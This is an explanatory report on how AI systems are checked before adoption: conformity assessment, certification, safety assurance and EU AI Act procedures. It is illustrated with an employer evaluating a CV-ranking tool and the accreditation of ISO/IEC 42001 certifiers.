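# Conformity assessment, certification, safety assurance and an organisation's own assessment of AI before adoption

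## What a check of an AI system consists of

Organisations check artificial intelligence (AI) systems in several ways before they rely on them. Conformity assessment demonstrates that a system, or something connected with it, meets stated requirements. In certification, an independent body demonstrates this and issues a statement of the result. Safety assurance builds justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In internal pre-deployment review, companies that develop AI examine their own models and systems before deciding whether to release them. In pre-adoption assessment, an organisation examines its proposed use of an AI tool before committing to it.

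In ordinary speech, people use these terms interchangeably, and a buyer learns very little from reading that a product is "independently assessed". The phrase could refer to a certificate for the seller's management procedures, a laboratory test of last year's version, or a consultant's memo. Five questions usually clarify what it means: what was examined, which requirement it was examined against, who examined it, what evidence they used, and what statement resulted and how long it is valid.

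### An employer and a ranking tool

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems, distinguishes between providers and deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. If an employer in the EU is considering another company's software to rank job applications, the software company is the provider and the employer would be the deployer. An employer that built its own ranking tool and used it under its own name would be both.

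The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe such a tool. The software compares CVs, skills, education and past placements with a job description or with records of earlier hiring. It produces scores, a ranking (a top five, say) or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit", which recruiters use to draw up a shortlist. Recruiters may override this output, but it remains a primary input to their decision. The Commission worries that the tool could rank lower or exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities.

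The Commission classes the tool as high-risk, the Act's category for lawful uses that carry extra requirements. Keeping a recruiter in charge of the final choice does not change this, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider says it is for. Instructions for use, technical documentation and sales materials all count as evidence of that purpose.

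The guidelines are still a draft for consultation. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, the requirements for high-risk uses of this sort apply from 2 December 2027. An employer that buys a system before then cannot count on the provider having completed the EU's procedure, so it has more reason to know how far it can rely on other checks.

### Objects and requirements

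*Conformity assessment* (2020), standard 17000 from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), provides a vocabulary for answering the five questions. It grew out of terms for certifying manufactured goods and contains nothing specific to AI. The standard defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", but the term also covers a process that demonstrates that a product does not meet them.

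The object is the thing to which the requirements apply. ISO/IEC allow it to be almost anything, including a product, a process, a set of data, a design, a claim, a person or a whole organisation. With the ranking tool, the object might be the software as sold, the data behind it, a single sentence about accuracy in the brochure, or the provider's quality management system, meaning the documented policies and procedures the provider uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. A good result for one of these does not guarantee a good result for the others, since a provider can keep exemplary records of how it develops software and still sell a tool that ranks nurses badly.

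A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated". Such requirements usually appear in laws, standards and technical specifications, though an employer could write its own, and they may be general or detailed. For audits, ISO/IEC add that the requirements are specified before the work starts, so that the auditor can obtain the relevant information.

A review with no requirement stated beforehand is therefore not conformity assessment, however careful it is. Suppose three of the employer's recruiters spend a fortnight with a trial version and write up everything that bothered them. They may well find a fault that no standard anticipated, such as lower scores for people who took parental leave. But their write-up cannot show that the tool fulfils a requirement, since nobody set one. If the write-up doesn't mention an issue, a reader cannot tell whether the tool handled it well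 or nobody checked. Now suppose the recruiters first write down that two applications differing only in the applicant's name must receive the same score. That is a specified requirement, and the part of their work that tests it can count as conformity assessment.

When many people need the same check, a conformity assessment scheme usually defines it in advance. The scheme is a set of rules that describes the objects to be checked, identifies the requirements and sets the method.

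### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify checks by the checker's relation to the object being checked. In a first-party activity, the checker is the person or organisation that provides the object, or is itself the object. In a second-party activity, the checker has a user's interest in the object. Second parties include purchasers, potential customers, consumer groups, and regulators that implement product legislation on the public's behalf. In a third-party activity, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

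A check is still first-party when an outside consultant does it on behalf of the organisation under review and that organisation controls the work. ISO/IEC give the example of internal audits by an outside consultant. A provider that commissions a consultant, sets the questions and directs the work has therefore obtained a first-party check. If an employer buying the provider's software hires and directs the consultant instead, the check is second-party.

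ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. Neither guarantees the other, since a scrupulous employee can be impartial while under an employer's control, and an independent outside firm can still favour a particular outcome.

Whether an assessor is a first or second party also depends on what is being assessed. An employer that examines a provider's software is a second party. If the same employer examines its own hiring procedure, in which the software is one step, it is a first party. The same people might do both examinations in the same week, but it is sensible to record them separately because the employer is assessing its own work when it examines the hiring procedure.

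### From evidence to a statement

Evidence can come from activities such as testing, inspection and auditing. A tester follows a set procedure to determine characteristics of the object, for instance by feeding the tool pairs of applications that differ only in the name and counting how often the score changes. An inspector examines the object against detailed requirements, or against general ones using professional judgement. For example, an experienced recruiter might look at the results screen and judge whether a colleague could realistically override a ranking. An auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils the requirements, for instance by reading the provider's records to see whether it retested the tool after each update.

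Verification and validation are also easy to confuse. Verification confirms that something is true. When applied to a claim, it concerns events or results that already exist, such as the error rate a provider reports from last year's test. Validation confirms that something is plausible for a specific intended use, such as a claim that the tool will work for warehouse jobs. The report of last year's test may be true without supporting the claim about warehouse jobs. Validation has another meaning in machine learning. The Act's "validation data" are data a provider uses to evaluate and tune a system during development, before considering any particular customer's use.

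Once the evidence has been collected, someone reviews whether it is suitable and adequate, then decides whether it demonstrates that the requirements are fulfilled. If it does, attestation can follow, which means issuing a statement that they are. A first party's attestation is called a declaration. A third party's is called certification, unless it concerns the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of a body that does conformity assessment, such as a certifier or a testing laboratory, in which case it is called accreditation. Ranking software is not such a body, so it cannot be accredited in this sense. If a brochure calls the software "accredited", either the word is misused or the accreditation belongs to the laboratory that ran the tests.

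ISO/IEC note that they have no term for a second party's attestation. The employer's own conclusion about the tool is an attestation of this kind, which may be one reason why such assessments go by so many names.

Every attestation has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics that it covers. How long it lasts depends partly on surveillance, ISO/IEC's term for systematically repeating the checks so that the statement stays valid. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw the statement, for example when the object no longer fulfils the requirements. A report without surveillance describes the object only as it was when checked, so it may soon be out of date if the provider updates the software every month. A statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

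### Assurance, wide and narrow

British policy documents use the broader term "assurance", which comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how a system functions, and evaluating means assessing its risks and impacts, for instance against benchmarks in standards. Communicating may mean producing an internal report, a dashboard or, in time, a certificate.

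The UK government offers a sample of six techniques:

- Risk assessment identifies what might go wrong, including damage to the organisation's own reputation.
- Algorithmic impact assessment anticipates wider effects on such things as equality, human rights and the environment.
- A bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias.
- A compliance audit reviews adherence to internal policies, regulations and legal requirements.
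- Conformity assessment demonstrates whether a product or system meets relevant requirements before it reaches the market.
- Formal verification establishes, often by mathematical proof, whether a system satisfies specific requirements.

An earlier list, the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has eight entries. It leaves out risk assessment and adds certification, performance testing and impact evaluation, which is an impact assessment done after the system is in use. Neither list is a strict classification, since certification is a kind of conformity assessment.

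It is less clear how rigorous a check must be to count as "assurance". DSIT accepts an organisation's own values as criteria, alongside regulation, standards and ethical guidelines. The 2024 guidance is stricter in one place, where it states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Yet its example of a risk assessment mentions no technical standard. In that example, an online education company collects staff concerns through workshops and questionnaires, and its internal auditors quantify and benchmark the risks. This would be advice under the quoted sentence, although the guidance lists risk assessment as an assurance technique.

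"Conformity assessment" also means different things in different sources. ISO/IEC allow any party to do it. The UK government's fuller explanation of the term reserves it for an independent party that has no interest in the system as a user. In the EU's Act it covers only the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, so a check against a customer's own requirements would not qualify. When a provider tells the employer that it has "done a conformity assessment", the employer can usefully ask which requirements the assessment covered and who did it.

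The UK government's illustration of a bias audit resembles the employer's situation. A company has built and trained an AI system to sift job candidates. A third-party auditor agrees the scope with the company's staff, obtains data and access to the systems, and measures the outcomes. The auditor finds that applicants from one area get through the sift more often than others do, which matters because where people live can be linked to their ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor recommends changes and helps the developers make them.

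Here the object and the evidence are clear. The requirement is less clear, because the illustration includes no figure for how large a difference would be unfair. The check produces findings and recommendations, with no attestation and no period of validity. For the company, that may be more useful than a certificate. Another employer considering the same model could learn from the findings, but could not treat them as a statement that the model meets any requirement.

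Safety assurance is narrower than assurance in the British sense. The UK government wants assurance to serve five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. People doing safety assurance ask only whether a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, and they often set out their answer in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A ranking tool that gave rejected applicants no explanation and no appeal could do badly on transparency and redress without being unsafe in this sense. Whether unfair ranking counts as a safety matter depends on which harms the people making the safety case chose to include.

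### Who holds which information

A checker's findings depend on the material it can see. The provider of the ranking tool holds the most technical material: the model, whatever training data it controls, its own test results, and the technical documentation. Under the Act as amended, the provider draws up that documentation to give national authorities and notified bodies, not customers, what they need to assess the system. A notified body is a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated for work under EU law. The Act defines a separate document for the deployer, here the employer. This is the instructions for use, which cover in particular the system's intended purpose and proper use. Beyond that, the employer has the sales material and whatever it can secure by contract.

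The employer has information that the provider lacks, including its vacancies, applications and hiring records, and it can find out how its recruiters treat a ranked list when they are tired. But it may lack the data it needs to look for discrimination, because it may never have recorded applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities. The European Union's 2026 amendment exceptionally allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards, but does not require them to look for bias.

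Before a trial, neither the provider nor the employer knows how the tool ranks the employer's applicants for its jobs. To find out, they have to run the provider's software on the employer's files.

Third-party assurance firms cite a lack of access to information about AI systems as a barrier to their work, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Their clients may want to protect commercial secrets or give priority to delivering the product. Some clients are unaware of the risks their systems pose, and some fear that sharing too much would weaken security. An independent checker can therefore know less about a system than the client, which has the most to gain from a good result.

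The five practices overlap. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, and a developer's internal review is first-party conformity assessment when the developer measures its model against requirements it stated in advance. The answers to the five questions still typically differ from one practice to another.

| Practice | What is examined? | Against which requirement? | By whom? | On what evidence? | What statement, and for how long? |
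|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Any object with stated requirements | Specified requirements from any source | First, second or third party | Tests, inspections or audits | Statement of conformity, while it remains valid |
| Certification | Product, process, service, management system or person | Requirements of the certification scheme | Independent third party | Tests or audits under the scheme | Certificate, until expiry or withdrawal |
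| Safety assurance | A system in a stated use | An acceptable level of safety | Usually the developer or operator | Argument with supporting evidence | Safety case, while its assumptions hold |
| Internal pre-deployment review | A model or system before release | The developer's own criteria | The developer | Mainly the developer's own tests | Release decision, for the version reviewed |
| Pre-adoption assessment | A proposed use of a tool | The deployer's needs and legal duties | The deployer | Provider's documents and a local trial | Adoption decision, until the tool or use changes |

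## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. The provider must complete it before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. Outside bodies are involved mainly in biometrics and in products such as lifts and medical devices, where other EU laws already required outside checks.

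*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these rules in July 2026. Commentary written before then can be wrong about who must audit what.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6 of the Act, a system can be high-risk through product law or through its use. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that the product route has two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third party to assess the product. Software that decides when a lift's doors may close would meet both conditions, because lifts always need a third-party assessment. The same kind of software in a product that needs no third-party assessment would not be high-risk by this route.

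The European Union clarified and narrowed this route in 2026. Software that serves only comfort, convenience, efficiency or similar ends does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, lift software that only shortens waiting times is outside the class if a fault in it could not hurt anyone. Products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference, are also outside the class.

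The other route depends on the system's purpose. Annex III lists eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The ranking tool is high-risk under the employment area, and product law plays no part in that classification.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. Jacobs and colleagues mention systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, or only prepare an assessment. Software that converts every CV to the same page layout might qualify. The ranking tool would not, because recruiters rely on its output when they draw up a shortlist. The exemption also excludes any Annex III system that profiles people, and software probably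 cannot score applicants on their skills and experience without profiling them.

The provider decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities may ask for the reasoning, but the Act gives customers no such right. If a provider tells an employer that its hiring software is "not high-risk", the employer has little more than the provider's opinion to rely on, so it has good reason to ask for the document.

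### What a high-risk system must satisfy

The requirements for the system itself are in Articles 8 to 15:

- Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life.
- Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, including checks for bias.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation.
- Article 12 requires the system to keep logs automatically.
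- Article 13 requires instructions that let deployers understand and use the output.
- Article 14 requires a design that allows people to oversee the system.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system. This requirement concerns the organisation's procedures, whereas Articles 8 to 15 concern the software and its documents.

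These requirements contain few figures. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. The Act does not set limits on how often the ranking tool may place a strong nurse near the bottom of the list, or on how far the average scores of men and women may differ. For now, the tool's provider has to turn the general wording into tests with pass marks.

### Internal control, step by step

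Article 43 determines which assessment procedure a provider must follow. For the areas in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment, it prescribes the internal control procedure in Annex VI. This procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (quoted from SpringLex, an online copy of the Act).

Annex VI has three steps. The provider of the ranking tool first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. Its compliance manager might look for a written procedure for testing each new version, and for the name of the person responsible for it. The provider then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. For example, it would compare the description of the training data with Article 10, and the screen on which recruiters can override a ranking with Article 14. Lastly, it verifies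 that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale are consistent with the documentation.

In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this is entirely a first-party activity. The provider writes the documentation, runs the tests, sets the pass marks and judges the results. No outsider has to see the documentation before the tool reaches the market. Authorities can demand it later, which gives the provider a good reason to keep it in order, but they may never do so.

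Jacobs and colleagues point out another limit of Annex VI. It calls for a single assessment of the quality management system, including its monitoring arrangements, with no equivalent of the surveillance that an outside body would carry out. If a provider wrote a sound monitoring plan in 2027 and its staff had stopped following it by 2029, the provider would be breaking the Act, but no step in Annex VI would reveal this.

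### Biometrics and the outside assessment

Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems (point 1) may require a notified body. These include remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A provider may choose between internal control and the Annex VII procedure, which involves a notified body, if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards made at the Commission's request) or common specifications (which the Commission can adopt itself). Otherwise, it must use the Annex VII procedure.

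Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and then examines the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and can test the system itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. It then audits the quality management system periodically, and may run more tests on the AI system during these audits.

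The provider may choose any notified body designated for the work. But for systems meant for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body, according to SpringLex. In 2026, the European Union made the Commission responsible for the outside assessment when one company makes both a biometric system and the general-purpose AI model it runs on (a model that can serve many different tasks). The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

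Most of the harmonised standards do not exist yet, so a provider of face-recognition software cannot fully apply them and has to go to a notified body unless the Commission adopts common specifications. The provider of a recruitment ranking tool uses internal control whether or not the standards exist. Until they do, it has no agreed European benchmark for assessing its tool and relies on its own reading of the law.

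### Products that already have a procedure

For AI in products, the Act mostly uses the procedures in existing EU product laws. Many of these laws draw on a 2008 template of eight modules, A to H, some with variants. In module A the manufacturer controls its own production and needs no outside body. In module B a notified body examines a product type, and in module C the manufacturer then ensures that its production matches that type. In module F a notified body verifies the products themselves, and in module G it verifies a single unit. In module H a notified body audits the manufacturer's full quality assurance system, and variant H1 adds a design examination.

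Jacobs and colleagues mapped these modules onto the product laws in Section A of Annex I, whose products are assessed against the AI Act's own requirements. They found that every module is available for at least some products. Toy makers, for instance, use module A if they apply harmonised standards, and modules B and C together if they do not. Annex VII most resembles module H1, which these laws rarely offer. Medical devices have separate procedures.

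Article 43(3) requires the provider to follow the product law's procedure and to include the AI Act's requirements in it. For example, if a gas boiler's flame control relies on AI, a notified body that examines the boiler type under module B also examines whether the flame control meets Articles 8 to 15. As amended, the article also requires assessment and surveillance of the quality management system and applies the Annex VII rules on documentation and testing.

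Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. A company that makes a toy with an AI safety component cannot use this option until such standards or specifications exist.

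The amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covered vehicles and aircraft. Most of the AI Act, including Article 43, does not apply directly to products in Section B. The Commission must instead write corresponding AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until that regulation has AI standards of its own, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they meet the new requirements.

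| System | Procedure | Who checks? | Outside surveillance of quality management? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Annex VI | Provider | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards or specifications fully applied | Annex VI or VII | Provider or notified body | Only under Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | Annex VII | Notified body, or a public authority in its place | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
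| AI in Section A products | Product law's procedure plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body | Yes, as a rule | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Machinery Regulation | Depends on the machine and module | Depends on the module | 2 August 2028 |

### Declaration, CE marking and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, states that it meets the Act's requirements, and makes the provider responsible for that statement. The provider then applies the CE marking, which can be digital for software. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider must also register itself and the system in the EU database before the system goes on sale.

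The declaration is a first-party attestation even when a notified body has issued a certificate in support of it. The CE marking does not make the declaration an official approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A ranking tool should have no such number, and the employer can infer nothing about the tool's quality from its absence.

### What EN 18286 covers

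If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is called a presumption of conformity. Providers may demonstrate compliance in another way, but they must then justify their method.

One such standard exists for high-risk AI: EN 18286:2026, on quality management, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that they adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect under the Act on 14 October, when the Commission published its decision citing it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard especially to Article 17.

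If the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants follows EN 18286 in full, authorities will presume that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, which settles the first step of Annex VI. This presumption does not cover whether the tool itself meets Articles 9 to 15, so the standard makes less difference to someone buying the tool. Article 17 does require procedures for managing risks and data, which those articles also cover, but a provider can follow the procedures carefully and still have too few older applicants in its training data. The standard also does not let providers of biometric systems choose internal control, because that choice depends on standards for the AI system itself.

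A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited that standard under the AI Act. Under the 2026 amendment, however, a system that meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. It must still meet that article's accuracy and robustness requirements.

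### The missing standards

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the other standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. As of October 2026, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

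The people who write these standards have to make more than technical decisions. A standard on bias, for example, may require them to decide which differences between groups count as unfair and how to measure them. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the Commission's request left private bodies to make discretionary choices about protecting fundamental rights.

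The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group objected that CEN and CENELEC need not publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and alleged that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests among participants. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission how it would review the content of the standards, whether it had the expertise to do so, and whether it would consider replacing deficient standards with common specifications.

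The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, it publicly asked for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act on this request. If nothing changes, a future provider could truthfully tell the employer that its tool meets the European standard on bias, and the employer might have no way to find out who chose the limits or what they argued about.

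### Notified bodies

Only bodies that a member state has designated under the Act may carry out assessments under Annex VII, and only for the types of system in their designation. The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules partly because of delays in setting up the national framework for conformity assessment. To speed up designation, the amendment lets a body apply once under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law offers such a procedure.

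It also contains a transitional rule for notified bodies that already work under a product law in Section A. They may assess high-risk AI in those products if their existing notification shows that they meet certain of the Act's requirements on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. A recital (explanatory text that precedes the articles) describes their power to assess as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it is unclear what happens to a body that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision when that period ends.

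Member states must describe each notified body's designation with codes from a new annex. There are codes for biometric systems, for the various product laws, and for underlying technologies such as text processing or generative AI, but none for recruitment, because the Act gives notified bodies no role there. If the brochure for the ranking tool advertises approval by a notified body under the AI Act, the employer can therefore tell that the claim is wrong, although an outside firm may well have examined the tool under a private contract.

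For biometrics, the shortage of standards and the slow designation of notified bodies could reinforce each other. Providers without harmonised standards to apply will need a notified body by December 2027, and they can only use one that a member state has designated by then.

### Dates, and an exemption for older systems

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The reasons it gave were missing standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

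An exemption for systems already on the market may matter more to the employer than either date. The high-risk rules apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. A system counts as already on the market once the first unit of its type and model has been sold in the EU. If the provider first sells its ranking tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it could still sell the tool to new customers in 2030 without completing the Annex VI assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

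The employer should therefore ask when the provider first sold this model in the EU and what it has changed since. If the software changes every month, the provider may struggle to argue that the design is still the original, though small updates do not necessarily add up to a significant change.

### Do borrowed procedures suit AI?

Jacobs and colleagues make the most detailed case against the Act's reliance on other product laws. They work for the German Accreditation Body, which assesses the competence of certifiers and laboratories, but write in their own names. The journal accepted their article in March 2026, when the amendment was still a proposal, so some of their criticism concerns wording that the EU has since replaced.

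Their main complaint was that a product with high-risk AI could pass conformity assessment without anyone auditing the provider's quality management system. Modules B, C, F and G do not require such an audit, and the original Article 43(3) did not add one. They argue that an assessor cannot learn enough from a one-off inspection if a system keeps learning or nobody can fully predict its behaviour, so the assessor also needs to know how the organisation deals with surprises. The argument about continued learning is weaker for a model that stays fixed between updates, but unpredictable behaviour is still a problem for such a model.

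The amended article addresses this complaint for products in Section A. It includes both the audit and the rules on examining and testing the system. The Commission's proposal would have added the audit but deleted those rules. Jacobs and colleagues had found that, under module H, an assessor could then have approved the paperwork and procedures without testing the AI at all.

The Annex VII rules on auditing quality management assume a notified body does the work, but some manufacturers may still use a route that involves no outside body if they apply harmonised standards throughout. The amended article does not specify who would audit them. The gap is larger for machinery, which Article 43(3) no longer covers. The mapping by Jacobs and colleagues shows that even machines in the strictest category can go through modules B and C, or module G. The Commission must add the content of Article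 17 to the Machinery Regulation's requirements, but unless it or the legislator also changes the procedures, a manufacturer could have to run a quality management system that no outside body has to audit.

A second criticism is that the Act may not classify an AI safety component as high-risk even if it makes a formerly harmless product dangerous. Such a component is high-risk only if the product around it already needed an outside assessment, and legislators mostly drew up those product categories without AI in mind. Machinery law partly corrects for this by requiring outside assessment of safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning, but most of the other product laws have no such rule. The criticism still applies because the amendment does not change this structure.

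EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, even in the highest class of device risk, unless they are implants. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs a diagnosis or treatment where a wrong decision could kill the patient. Because of the exemption, such software can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class and so avoid every requirement in Articles 8 to 15. They suspect that the legislator overlooked this case. The 2026 amendment did not close the gap.

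Some products need an outside assessment only if the manufacturer does not apply harmonised standards. The original text left room for dispute about whether AI in such products was high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it was, and the amendment supports their reading. Under the amended Article 43(3), a high-risk classification does not take away the manufacturer's choice of procedure. This rule would make little sense if having that choice kept the product out of the high-risk class.

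Their evidence is a close reading of legal texts, which shows what the procedures permit but not how often a dangerous product would pass them.

### The case for the design

The Commission wanted from the start to avoid having the same product assessed twice, an aim that Jacobs and colleagues trace to its 2020 white paper. If the maker of the AI-controlled boiler had to follow two procedures, it might need two notified bodies and two sets of documents for one flame control, and the two bodies might ask for incompatible changes. A shared template for product laws lets one assessor consider the burner and the software together. This is arguably cheaper, and also safer because the burner and the software can fail together.

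Cost is the other consideration, and the template has modules so that legislators can match the burden of an assessment to the risk of the product. The original Act let small and medium-sized providers submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. In 2026 the European Union extended this to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category. It also empowered the Commission to limit particular AI requirements for products already covered by a law that protects people at least as well. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the legislator prioritised avoiding extra burdens over responding adequately to the risks of some systems.

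The argument about duplicate checks is sound for boilers and lifts, but it doesn't justify internal control for hiring software, which has no earlier product assessment to duplicate. The reason the Act's recitals give there is that certifiers had little experience with this kind of AI, so outside assessment should start with a narrow scope. That was a fair description of certifiers in 2024, and the Act allows the Commission to extend Annex VII to recruitment and the other areas later. Until it does, job applicants depend on the provider's honesty and competence, and on authorities that look at the file only after the tool is in use.

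### What a finished assessment gives the employer

If the provider has completed Annex VI properly, the employer knows that a named company has examined the tool against the Act's requirements and has accepted legal responsibility for declaring that it meets them. There is also a technical file that authorities can demand. The instructions for use must state the tool's level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, so the employer can compare that figure with the results of its own trial.

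The declaration does not establish whether that figure is good enough, because the provider chose the pass marks itself, before seeing this employer's vacancies or applicants. A tool can meet the Act's requirements for its intended purpose and still rank warehouse applicants poorly at one site, or do harm because recruiters never look below the top five. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and the original assessment does not cover uses outside the intended purpose. The employer also keeps its own duties, which for some deployers include a fundamental rights impact assessment.

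An outside assessment would add a second check, though notified bodies in other sectors have approved manufacturers whose products later proved seriously defective. Jacobs and colleagues warn that even after an outside assessment, the CE marking would not protect the provider against product liability. They add that completing the procedure often does not show that a product meets every mandatory safety requirement. The employer can ask for the declaration of conformity, then for the pass marks behind it and the reasons for choosing them. The Act does not oblige the provider to share the pass marks or the reasons, so the employer needs to ask for them before signing the contract.

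## Certification and the accreditation of certifiers

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of the ranking tool assesses its own product, so an employer that wants an independent opinion has to get it from someone else. The provider may offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. These are the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation provides, develops or uses AI.

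The certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined, and on whether anyone has examined the certifier.

### Who checks the certifier

A firm generally needs no licence to issue certificates, so accreditation is meant to help buyers identify competent certifiers. A scheme owner, which may be a public authority, a trade association or the certifier itself, develops and maintains the rules for a type of certificate. An accreditation body assesses whether a certifier is competent and impartial enough to apply those rules. The certifier audits an organisation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that the organisation can show its customers. ISO and IEC wrote the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 but do not issue certificates.

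Each kind of body in the chain has its own standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report, arranges these standards in levels, from the rules for accreditation bodies to the requirements for the certified organisation or product. The table shows the main standards.

| What the body does | Standard for the body | Example with the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
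| Certifies management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Audits how the provider manages its AI work |
| Certifies products, processes or services | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifies a version of the tool |
| Tests | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measures how often a changed name changes the score |
| Inspects | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines the screen where recruiters override a ranking |
| Verifies or validates claims | ISO/IEC 17029 | Checks the accuracy figure in the brochure |
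| Certifies people | ISO/IEC 17024 | Examines an auditor's knowledge |
| Accredits any of these bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 | Assesses the certifier that audited the provider |

Accreditation bodies recognise each other's work through an international arrangement, so a buyer in Spain can give weight to a Dutch accreditation. According to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, a new organisation took over this arrangement on 1 January 2026. It replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), whose names may still appear on older paperwork.

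An accreditation body examines a certifier's documents and observes its staff during audits. The Philippine accreditation body, PAB, has a 59-page *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), in which the certifier notes where its own manual or procedures meet each requirement. PAB then adds its findings. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) observed audits in the UK, the United States, China and India during its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001, which began with seven certifiers.

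Accredited certificates for AI management are fairly new. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, and the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2025) announced in November 2025 that it was the first certifier to gain UKAS accreditation for the standard. BSI also held accreditation from the Dutch body, RvA. ISOQAR, which was also in the UKAS pilot, had gained UKAS accreditation by March 2026 (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026). The pilot has since ended, and UKAS is inviting further applications (UKAS, *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*).

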